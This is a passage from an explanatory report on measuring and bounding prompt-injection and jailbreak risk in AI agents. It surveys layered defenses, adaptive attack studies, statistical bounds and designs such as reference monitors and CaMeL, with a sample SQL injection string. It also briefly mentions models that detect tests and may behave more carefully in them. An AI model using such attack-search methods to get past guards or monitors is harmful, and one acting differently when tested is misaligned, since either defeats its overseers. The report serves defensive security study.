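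### Layered defenses in the Gandalf game

The game that Pfister and colleagues studied gives better evidence about persistent attackers because players could see the model's answers and revise their attacks. It collected about 280,000 prompts from more than 15,000 players. After two easier levels, players faced three defenses one at a time in random order: a filter for certain strings, such as "password", the model-based checker, and a longer set of instructions telling the model to protect the password. The final level combined all three.

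Everyone who reached the final level had already beaten each defense separately, but only 2.9 to 6.4 percent of them beat the defenses combined, depending on the model's task. This is strong evidence that layering defenses can make attacks harder.

The size of the effect is less certain. The low percentages seem to include players who cleared the earlier levels and then stopped. In an appendix that counts individual sessions, success rates on the final level range from 0 to 42 percent, depending on the task and the model. The players who reached that level were also better than average, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for the earlier levels.

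Pfister and colleagues then took the last prompt from each session against a single defense and ran it against all three. They left out prompts that a short set of protective instructions had already stopped. Of the remaining prompts, 14.5 percent were blocked by all three defenses and 87 percent by at least one, so the defenses had different weaknesses. However, each player had written the prompt to beat one defense, and someone attacking all three at once would probably do better.

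To test the effect on ordinary users, the researchers also sent the defenses 1,000 general chatbot requests and 60 borderline ones, which were harmless but chosen to set off false alarms, such as a question about how ciphers work. Blocking a request when any of the three defenses flagged it stopped 38 percent of the borderline requests, compared with about 1 percent when all three had to flag it.

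The researchers scored each way of combining the three defenses by averaging the share of attacks blocked and the share of borderline requests allowed. Blocking when any defense objected scored 0.75, and blocking only when all three objected scored 0.57. The best rule, which blocked on some combinations of objections but not others, scored 0.79. A developer who cared more about security or about convenience would weight the two shares differently and might choose another rule.

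The general requests caused far fewer false alarms. With GPT-3.5, the individual defenses had false alarm rates of 8.7, 6.5 and 5.6 percent. If the alarms had been independent, the combined rate would have been about 19 percent, but it was 11 percent, presumably because the defenses often flagged the same requests. With GPT-4o-mini, the combined rate was 2.2 percent, nearly all of it due to the string filter.

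The longer instructions also changed the answers that the model did give, which a count of false alarms doesn't capture. With GPT-4, the typical answer was about 15 percent shorter than without any defense, which suggests that users were getting less help.

Another layer used a player's history, which the others ignored. It ended the session once the player had set off the combined defense three times. In a simulation, this stopped 75 percent of the successful attackers whose final prompt had passed all three defenses, because their earlier attempts had already set off three alarms. But it could also lock out a legitimate user who kept asking borderline questions, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who succeeded on the first try.

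### Choosing guards that miss different attacks

If a developer can run only two guards, the two with the lowest miss rates may not be the best pair, as Littlewood and Strigini explain. Suppose half of the attacks on the email assistant contain an order to ignore earlier instructions and half look like ordinary requests. Guards A and B both scan the text for suspicious wording. Guard C compares the action the assistant proposes with what its owner asked for.

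| | Misses among override orders | Misses among ordinary-looking requests | Misses overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Guard B | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Guard C | 38% | 2% | 20% |
| A and B together | 0.04% | 3.24% | 1.64% |
| A and C together | 0.76% | 0.36% | 0.56% |

C is the worst guard on its own, but it is a better partner for A than B is. The figures for pairs assume that the guards fail independently within each type of attack. Even if they don't, a pair can't miss more attacks of a given type than the guard that is better against that type. A and C together therefore miss at most 2 percent of attacks overall, whereas A and B could miss as many as 10 percent.

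The advantage of A and C over A and B grows if attackers adapt by using only ordinary-looking requests. A and B together then miss 3.24 percent of attacks, nine times as many as A and C.

To make this comparison, a developer has to know how often each guard misses each type of attack and which types to expect. Littlewood and Strigini complained that most evaluations of intrusion detectors reported only averages. The developer also needs tests of the complete stack, both on harmless requests and against attackers trying to get past all of it. Results for single defenses, such as the twelve that researchers broke one at a time in a study Munirathinam cites, can't replace those tests.

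A new guard is most likely to help if it uses information that the existing ones lack. For the refund request, that could be a record of what the department head has approved. A reference monitor could check that record before any money moved, however convincing the email was.

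## How can the risk that remains be measured?

The most direct way to measure a defense is to attack it and count how many attacks succeed. But the tests of web-browsing agents showed that the same product can look nearly perfect against one set of attacks and useless against another.

### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, so it takes few resources to run, anyone can repeat it, and products can be compared on the same attacks. But developers often train or tune a defense on attacks much like the ones in the test, and a real attacker whose attack fails will try something else.

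*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defenses with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

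| Type of defense | Defense | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
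| | MELON | 76–95% |

On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had success rates as low as 1 percent, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2 percent.

Data Sentinel and MELON both rely on a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel prompts a second model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless summarizing task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the text it read probably caused the call. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76 percent of the time even when the attacker didn't know about the second run, and 95 percent when the attacker did.

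Three of the four kinds of attacker were programs that repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results, and used the best attacks to produce the next batch. The first used the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would affect the output. The second trained a language model to write attacks and rewarded it for progress. The third kept a pool of attacks and had a language model vary the most promising. The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest. On a selected subset of the tests, the third program succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the humans as a group succeeded every time.

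These percentages don't estimate how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and for the detectors they gave the search program the detector's confidence score. They say they wanted to find out whether a defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They also warn that the percentages aren't necessarily comparable across defenses, because they tested each defense on the benchmarks its own developers had used.

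The human results are harder to dismiss on these grounds because the participants had only limited information and feedback. They still produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. Without the number of attempts, these counts can't show which defense was strongest. The near-zero rates were accurate for the attacks the developers had tried, but they didn't predict what would happen when people tried new ones.

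### More tries or better tries

An adaptive attacker usually gets more tries than a static test allows, and the extra tries help even if the attacker learns nothing from them. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at ICML in 2026, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios. The attacker could see the defender's earlier responses and change its approach, while the defender started afresh each round. Only 0 to 1 percent of attacks succeeded on the first turn, but 8.3 to 19.0 percent succeeded over 15 rounds, depending on the defender.

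If every turn has an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who learns nothing will succeed within 15 turns about 14 percent of the time, which is in the middle of the measured range. The benchmark shows that a one-turn test greatly understates the risk, but much of the increase might come from repetition rather than adaptation. A test could isolate the effect of adapting by also giving a static attacker 15 different attacks.

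The averages also hide large differences between scenarios. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, at 8.3 and 11.1 percent, but in one scenario they succeeded 60 percent of the time against Opus and 7 percent against GPT-5.4. The sample for a single scenario is small, so the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, from 36 to 80 percent for Opus and from 1 to 30 percent for GPT-5.4. This difference still matters more than the averages to a company whose agent does similar work.

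The full *Adaptive Adversaries* paper (2026) also describes replaying saved attacks, which separates those that work again on the same model from those that carry over to another. Attacks that carry over matter more to a buyer who plans to switch models, because attacks that beat the old model may be of little use for measuring the new one's risk.

### Success by number of attempts

The clearest way to report the effect of repeated attempts is a curve showing the chance of at least one success after 1, 10 or 100 attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes such figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan planted injections in the material the model read while coding. It succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt,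 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred.

If every attempt had the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If attempts were independent, a 4.7 percent chance of success on each would give an attacker a 38 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99 percent chance in a hundred. The measured figures are lower, although an adaptive attacker should, if anything, do better than this.

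This is probably because tasks differ in difficulty. The attacker succeeds quickly on some, and further attempts on those add nothing to the total. Later attempts can add to it only on the remaining tasks, where the attacker has little chance. Because (1 − p)ᵏ is a convex function of p, the average survival rate across tasks with different values of p is always at least as high as the rate the formula gives for the average p.

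The table compares the measured figures with those for independent attempts and for two made-up mixtures of tasks. In mixture A, each attempt has a 7.46 percent chance of success on 63 percent of tasks and no chance on the rest. In mixture B, the chance is 7.65 percent on 61 percent of tasks and 0.05 percent on the rest.

| Attempts | Measured | All tasks alike | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
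| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% | 33.7% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| 1,000 | | about 100% | 63.0% | 76.3% |
| 10,000 | | about 100% | 63.0% | 99.7% |

Both mixtures fit all three measurements to within half a percentage point, but their predictions for an attacker with 10,000 attempts are very different. When a curve seems to level off, the remaining tasks may be safe, or they may just take more attempts to break. The only way to tell is to make more attempts or to understand why the attacks on those tasks failed.

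The average can also mislead the owner of a particular agent. In mixture A, the average risk after 100 attempts is 63 percent, but each owner's risk is either nearly 100 percent or zero.

The type of agent can make a larger difference than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document Anthropic published with the model to describe its tests. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model instead operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without additional safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded was 78.6 percent without those safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Someone who saw only the coding result could reasonably conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

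### Figures for newer models

Developers now report much lower rates for some attacks. In *GPT-Red* (July 2026), OpenAI wrote that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring too close to perfect for the tests to distinguish one model from another. It therefore trained GPT-Red, a model that searches for successful attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct attacks. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 percent of the time on average.

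*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the next model in the series, which correspond to failure rates of 0.01 percent for direct attacks and 2.87 percent for indirect ones. A low rate can rise sharply with repeated attempts, as when 4.7 percent became 63.0 percent after a hundred. TechRepublic points out that such percentages describe OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a real breach.

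An outside test of GPT-5.6 Sol had a very different result. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, adds attacks to realistic office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor bases the attacks on ones its staff have found in practice.

| Model | Attack success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
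| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, PromptArmor's rate is almost nine times the 3.77 percent from OpenAI's own indirect tests. The two rates could both be correct, because the tasks, goals and attacks differed. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to find and fix weaknesses before release, so its models may be unusually good at resisting GPT-Red. PromptArmor has an interest in high rates, since it wants to show that its attacks still work where other benchmarks fail.

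The intervals are too wide to rank most of the leading models. Those for Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 overlap, although the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 is probably real. The intervals may also understate the uncertainty. Every percentage on the leaderboard matches a whole number of successes out of 210, and PromptArmor's notes give "k=5". If this means 42 cases with five runs each, the runs of one case will tend to succeed or fail together, so 210 runs carry less information than 210 different cases would.

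Newer models don't always resist attacks better. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sequences of actions. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out weeks later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it had seen jailbreak resistance get worse and had adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting tests. A model that detects tests might behave more carefully in them than in real use, and the measured rate of successful attacks would then be too low.

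A security figure should also come with the false alarm rate of the same version. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests than before, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. If that is right, users got a large improvement that no attack success rate would show, but weaker safeguards could have produced the same drop by letting attacks through.

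### What zero successes can prove

Suppose testers make n attempts and none succeeds. The true rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how far above. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

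After 300 attempts without a success, one can be 95 percent confident that the success rate is below 1 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take three million attempts without a success.

The 200 failed attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding environment give an upper bound of 1.5 percent on the success rate, if the attempts were independent. But if the rate were 1.5 percent, an attacker who made another 200 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. In general, a test with no successes can't rule out that an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did would succeed.

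The output check that let no secret through in 15,000 attacks has a tighter bound of 0.02 percent. But its code is probably better evidence than the statistics, because an engineer can read it and work out which cases the check must catch.

The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. If the 200 attempts were rewordings of ten ideas, and rewording made no difference, the testers would have only ten independent results. The bound would then be about 26 percent. The rule also assumes that the judge recognizes a success. Nasr and colleagues found that automatic judges can be unreliable, since they are models too and an attack can fool them. The researchers therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

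The most demanding assumption is that future attacks come from the same source as the tested ones. If they don't, even a million failed attempts in testing put no bound on the success rate of future attacks.

### Attack types that haven't appeared yet

A test can also contain a clue about what it has missed. Suppose an analyst sorts 1,000 attacks into types and finds that 40 of the types occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next attack belongs to a type nobody has seen:

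chance of an unseen type ≈ types seen once / attacks observed = 40 / 1,000 = 4%

This works because the next attack is in nearly the same position as any attack in the collection. Each of the 40 attacks that were the only ones of their type would have been new to somebody who had seen the other 999, and those 40 make up 4 percent of the collection.

Counting the attack types that appear only once in a collection is a useful check on a list of patterns. If almost every attack belongs to a type that appears repeatedly, the list's author has probably seen most of what that source produces. If many types appear only once, many new types are likely to follow.

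The estimate depends on what counts as a type. If an analyst treats each wording as its own type, nearly every type will occur only once, while a category as broad as "tricks the model" will leave nothing new to find. A sensible definition would group attacks that the same fix would stop. The estimate also includes new types of attack that would fail. If a quarter of new types would get past the defense, the 4 percent chance that the next attack is new becomes a 1 percent chance that it is both new and successful.

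The estimate also covers only attacks from the source that was sampled. When Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacking models, they found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best single model had found. An analyst who applied Good–Turing to one model's attacks might correctly conclude that this model would produce few new ones, but would learn nothing about the attacks the other two could find.

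### Forecasting failures that are too rare to observe

A model that answers millions of people will receive requests that don't appear in any test of a few thousand requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a 2025 paper by Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, proposes a way to estimate the risk from these requests.

Estimating the probability that each request will produce a harmful answer gives much more information than recording only whether it did. Suppose two models each receive 1,000 requests and neither gives a harmful answer. The most dangerous request had a 1 in 500 chance of producing one from the first model and a 1 in a billion chance from the second. Counting failures gives both models the same score, although the first was much more likely to fail.

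Jones and colleagues then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, predicts that the largest probabilities, suitably transformed, lie roughly on a straight line. Extending that line gives forecasts for request volumes nobody has tested. The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as the researchers had used, for behaviors such as helping with dangerous chemicals.

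This method improves on the rule of three, which can never give a bound much below 3/n. But it needs access to the model's output probabilities, or many repeated samples, so an outside buyer may not be able to use it. The extended line also depends on the assumption that the larger set of requests resembles the smaller one, which is plausible when ordinary use grows but much less plausible when somebody is deliberately looking for the worst request.

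### Why an attacker breaks the sampling assumption

All of these methods estimate how common successful inputs are. An attacker, however, needs only one and can then keep using it.

Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past the email assistant's defenses every time. A test of 1,000 random wordings will probably produce no successes, and the resulting estimate that at most 0.3 percent of random wordings succeed will be correct. Because such wordings are rare, an attacker may need a long search to find one, but can then reuse it with a 100 percent success rate.

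Feedback can shorten an attacker's search. A person guessing a six-digit code may need up to a million tries, but if the lock shows after each try whether the first digit is right, then the second and so on, 60 tries are enough. A detector's confidence score can help an attacker in a similar way because it shows which of two failed attacks came closer, and even a plain refusal gives some information.

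Software testers have studied a related problem in fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find ones that crash it. The Good–Turing estimate works well for a simple fuzzer that always generates inputs in the same way. If the fuzzer has found no errors, any error would be new behavior, so the chance that the next input triggers an error is at most the chance that it makes the program do something new.

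Most modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new parts of the program and generate variations on them, so the chance of finding a given error rises during the test. In 2021, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz showed in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that this makes the standard estimates of residual risk substantially too low. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level may need a test orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to reach it. The researchers called this underestimation adaptive bias and developed estimates that correct for it.

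An adaptive attack on a language model has the same structure, with promising prompts instead of promising inputs, but the correction is less useful there. Böhme and colleagues could model how a fuzzer learns because a fuzzer follows a known procedure. A human attacker may read about a new trick and abandon the whole approach, and nobody could predict that from the attacker's earlier failures.

Testers can apply the same statistics to whole attack campaigns by treating each campaign, with its own budget and freedom to adapt, as one trial. If 30 campaigns by comparable teams all fail, the result supports the claim that fewer than about 10 percent of such campaigns succeed. The formula for expected loss requires this probability that a campaign succeeds. However, 30 campaigns cost far more than 30 prompts, and a bound of 10 percent is hardly reassuring.

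### Hours to a jailbreak

If a determined attacker will probably succeed in the end, it makes sense to measure how long that takes. Testers usually look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to answer all or nearly all forbidden questions of a given kind. An attacker who needs help with a multi-step project would find this much more useful than a trick that works on one question.

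The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. For questions about biological misuse, its experts needed about ten minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. A table of successes and failures would not show this difference in effort.

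Anthropic also counted hours of attempted attacks when it tested its Constitutional Classifiers, which check what goes into a model and what comes out. It trained them on examples that a language model had generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the tests in *Constitutional Classifiers* in early 2025. In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all ten questions.

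That version refused too many harmless requests, so the researchers built a more practical one. On 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts, the guards reduced the success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. They increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7 percent. Anthropic then put a guarded model online in February 2025 with eight forbidden questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got past all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

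The rule of three also applies to hours. No success in 3,000 hours suggests a rate below one per 1,000 hours. One success in 3,700 hours is compatible with a rate between about one per 660 hours and one per 146,000 hours, at 95 percent confidence. These calculations treat all hours as equal, but an expert's fortieth hour with a system is a stronger test than the first hour of somebody who joined out of curiosity, and 339 people working separately will repeat many of each other's failed attempts.

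Hours of effort are also hard to interpret without a definition of success. The public test had one success if only a universal jailbreak counts, and four if any way past the eight questions counts. In the email contest described earlier, the natural unit of effort was the submission. Submissions are easier to count than hours but leave out the time people spend thinking.

### Does effort predict harm?

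Effort gives some information about who can carry out an attack. A ten-minute jailbreak is available to almost anyone with a grudge, while seven hours of expert work will put off casual misusers. But the link between effort and expected loss depends on several other things, and for an attacker who wants money, the first is simply whether the attack pays:

hours × cost per hour < number of uses × gain per use

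Suppose an attacker's time is worth $100 an hour. An injection that takes seven hours to develop costs $700, so a single fraud that brings in $20,000 more than covers it. An injection that takes 300 hours costs $30,000, which one such fraud would not cover. But if the same injection works on 1,000 companies' assistants, the cost falls to $30 per company, and the defense deters few attackers.

How often an attacker can reuse an attack depends largely on how quickly the defender notices and fixes the vulnerability. A system that takes 20 hours to break but is fixed the next day may be safer than one that takes 200 hours and stays broken for a year. Neither the UK institute's hours nor Anthropic's include the time to notice and fix a vulnerability. Developers could report the time from the first successful attack to the fix, alongside the effort the attack required.

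For biological weapons, the calculation has little to do with profit. Very few people may make a serious attempt, but a single success could be catastrophic, and someone willing to spend months on the project won't give up after seven hours. Raising the effort required still reduces the number of people who could succeed, but it doesn't reduce the expected loss in proportion.

Getting past a guard doesn't always do harm, either. SecurityWeek reported on a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some of the answers hadn't come from the model and that the others contained only general information from public sources. Some caution is reasonable here, since Anthropic was judging a jailbreak of its own product. The distinction between getting past a guard and doing harm still matters, because an attacker may need far fewer hours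 to get an answer that merely breaks a rule than to get one that helps somebody build a weapon.

Anthropic grades jailbreaks by severity, which partly connects effort with harm. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. As with any search that finds nothing, the strength of this result depends on the searchers' effort and skill.

Automated attackers also make older figures for attack effort outdated. An attack that took hours of human work in early 2025 may cost much less now that a program can do part of the searching. A dated figure in dollars would probably stay accurate a little longer than one in hours, but it would also need updating whenever attackers got better tools.

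### How much depends on the testers

To a large extent, all these numbers measure the testers as much as the defense. A weak team will report a low success rate and a large number of hours, and the developer may take both as good news. The programs and the humans in the study by Nasr and colleagues got different results on the same defenses, as did OpenAI and PromptArmor on the same model.

But if a tester makes an assistant send the budget to a stranger, and somebody confirms that it was sent, the hole exists no matter how skilled the tester was. A failed attack is ambiguous, because either the defense was strong or the tester wasn't skilled enough. A measured success rate is therefore best read as a lower limit on what a better attacker with the same access and budget could achieve. Nasr and colleagues go further, arguing that a test can never prove a defense is robust and that the most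 a tester can do is try hard to break it and fail.

Testers can also provide evidence of their own skill. The simplest way is for the same team, with the same budget, to attack a defense whose weaknesses are already known. If the team finds none of them, its failure to break a new product is very little evidence that the product is secure. A developer could also plant a few weaknesses without telling the testers and count how many they find, though planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones.

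Two teams give more information than one. Suppose team A finds 20 weaknesses, team B finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. Team A has found 10 of team B's 15, or two thirds. If it found the same share of all weaknesses, there must be about 30 in total:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The teams have found 25 different weaknesses between them, so about five remain. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking some and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. In practice both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so the true number is probably higher than the estimate.

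The curve of successes against effort also helps. If a team was still finding new successful attacks in its last week, the test ended too soon, and more time would have raised the reported rate. A curve that has been flat for a long time is better evidence that the test ran long enough, although the two mixtures in the earlier table show that such a curve can start to rise again.

Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers full details of the defense, and that academics make their defenses easy for others to attack. Both steps make the results depend less on any one team's skill, because stronger testers can try later. A defense that has survived several such attempts by people with a reason to break it could still be broken, but the attacks' low success rate is much less likely to be due to unskilled testers.

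## How can an agent be limited whatever text it reads?

A test of an agent shows how often the testers' attacks worked, but a more skilled attacker could always succeed more often. For the most harmful actions, an engineer can sometimes avoid this problem by ensuring that nothing an attacker writes can trigger them. Web developers largely solved a similar problem with databases this way.

### How parameterized queries stopped SQL injection

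Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by surname. A careless programmer builds the database command by pasting whatever the visitor types between two quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

If the visitor types `x' OR '1'='1` instead of a name, the command becomes:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The visitor's first quotation mark ends the name early, so the database treats the rest of the input as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every customer's record.

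Filtering out quotation marks would stop a customer called O'Reilly from using the site, and attackers would look for tricks that don't need quotation marks. A parameterized query avoids the problem. The program first sends the command with a placeholder in it (`surname = ?`), and the database works out the command's structure. The program then supplies the surname. The database can no longer read the visitor's text as part of the command, so it searches for a customer with the surname `x' OR '1'='1` and finds none.

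Narisetty and colleagues conclude from this history that fixing the structure worked where detecting malicious input had not. The programmer doesn't need a list of attacks, because the protection is the same for every possible input.

### Why language models have no equivalent

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over to language models. A database handles commands and values differently, but a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can mark an email as data or train the model to ignore orders inside it, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

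David C prefers to compare prompt injection with a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using its authority on the attacker's behalf. A stranger who can't open the woman's mailbox can still write to her assistant, which can open it. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable".

This is a strong objection to looking for a parameterized query inside the model, but developers can also enforce the separation outside it. David C himself recommends safeguards that contain no language model and restrict what the system can do. A tool call is much easier to check than an email because it has a fixed format. Ordinary software can check the recipient's address in a proposed call and block the message, even if the model has been fooled.

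### A formal guarantee

Let u stand for the user's request and any other trusted data, and x for the untrusted text that the agent reads. Let A(u, x) be the list of protected actions that the agent then carries out. The guarantee is:

A(u, x) = A(u, x′) for every u and every pair of texts x and x′

If two inputs differ only in their untrusted text, the agent takes the same protected actions for both. Computer scientists call this kind of property noninterference. No test can establish it, just as no test can establish that the assistant never sends mail to strangers.

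The guarantee's usefulness depends on which actions it protects. If the woman asks only for a summary, her assistant can treat all sending as protected and never send anything. The summary itself can't be protected in this sense because it has to depend on her mail. If she asks the assistant to answer meeting requests, whether it sends a message also has to depend on her mail. She could still protect a narrower class of actions, such as sending mail to people outside her company. An attacker might then influence what her colleagues receive, but couldn't get mail sent to anyone outside the company.

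A similar property for secrets requires that nothing an attacker sees depends on the user's private data. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, argues that this is too strict for useful agents. For example, a calendar assistant fails the requirement if it shares its owner's free times with anyone who requests a meeting, even though the owner wants it to do this.

Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an injection never lets an attacker distinguish two values of the private data that would be indistinguishable through the reference agent, whatever input it received. A calendar assistant can still meet this definition if it obeys an email ordering it to send the calendar, because the attacker could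 have learned the same thing by requesting a meeting. It doesn't meet the definition if an email can get it to include a password-reset code, because the reference agent never sends the code.

Relative security is a weaker guarantee than it may sound. Suppose the reference agent lets an attacker make one guess at a secret number and answers yes or no. An agent that reveals the whole number when injected is still relatively secure, because for any two numbers, one guess to the reference agent could tell them apart. An agent that can't do anything is also relatively secure, so its developer has to test separately whether it can still do its job.

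### Reference monitors, least privilege and Biba's rule

Guarantees like these need a reference monitor to enforce them. The idea dates from the 1970s, and a reference monitor has to meet three requirements:

- Every action has to go through it, including less obvious ones such as opening a web address.
- An attacker must not be able to change it, even by way of the model.
- It has to be small enough for someone to verify that it works.

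A language model can't meet the third requirement. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) that nobody can prove a model will always enforce a policy correctly. If it is right 99 percent of the time, an attacker can look for the remaining 1 percent. A short program that compares an address with a list is much easier to verify. *Tether* (2026) includes a machine-checked verification of its policy engine and combines that engine with a sandbox that tracks an agent's processes, files and network calls.

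The monitor also needs a policy to enforce. The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the access its job requires. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for software projects, saying that the work is done. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but have no access to anything else in the user's account.

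Limiting permissions is harder for agents than for ordinary software. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, but an agent's purpose changes with each request. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by then it may already have read text from an attacker.

Under another classic rule, from Biba's model of integrity, a program that reads untrusted data drops to that data's integrity level and can no longer authorize anything that requires a higher level. Once the email assistant has read a stranger's message, it has no more authority than the stranger. David C quotes a similar rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing information from someone should have only that person's privileges.

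Dongol proved a version of this with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. If the monitor takes away every tool that an injection could call when the agent first reads untrusted text, and never gives it back, the agent is relatively secure. This holds whichever parts of the text the model treats as instructions. The theorem has several conditions:

- A trusted component must write the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text.
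- Each injected instruction must cause only a single tool call.
- The model must obey injections on a schedule fixed in advance, so that its timing can't depend on the private data.
- The attacker may see the contents and order of the agent's messages, but not when it takes each step.

The timing of revocation also matters. If the monitor revokes the mail tool just after the assistant reads a stranger's email, rather than in the same step, an injected call can get through first. Revoking the tool before the assistant looks up a secret doesn't fully solve this, because the assistant may already have private data in memory from an earlier session.

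A person's approval can leave a similar gap. Suppose the woman approves a reply, and the monitor treats this as permission for the next email, whatever it contains. An injected instruction can then make the agent use that permission to email private data before the planned reply goes out. To prevent this, the approval has to cover only the exact recipient and text.

Removing the mail tool does no harm if the woman wants only a summary, but it rules out any task where the assistant must read a message and then send one. CaMeL, FIDES and Progent are designed to allow more of these tasks without giving the attacker control.

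### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on the dual-model pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model makes decisions and another reads untrusted text. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison explains the system with a task that would suit the woman's assistant. The user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

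1. The first model, called the privileged model, sees only this request. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python: get the latest email, extract Bob's address from it, and send the reminder to that address.
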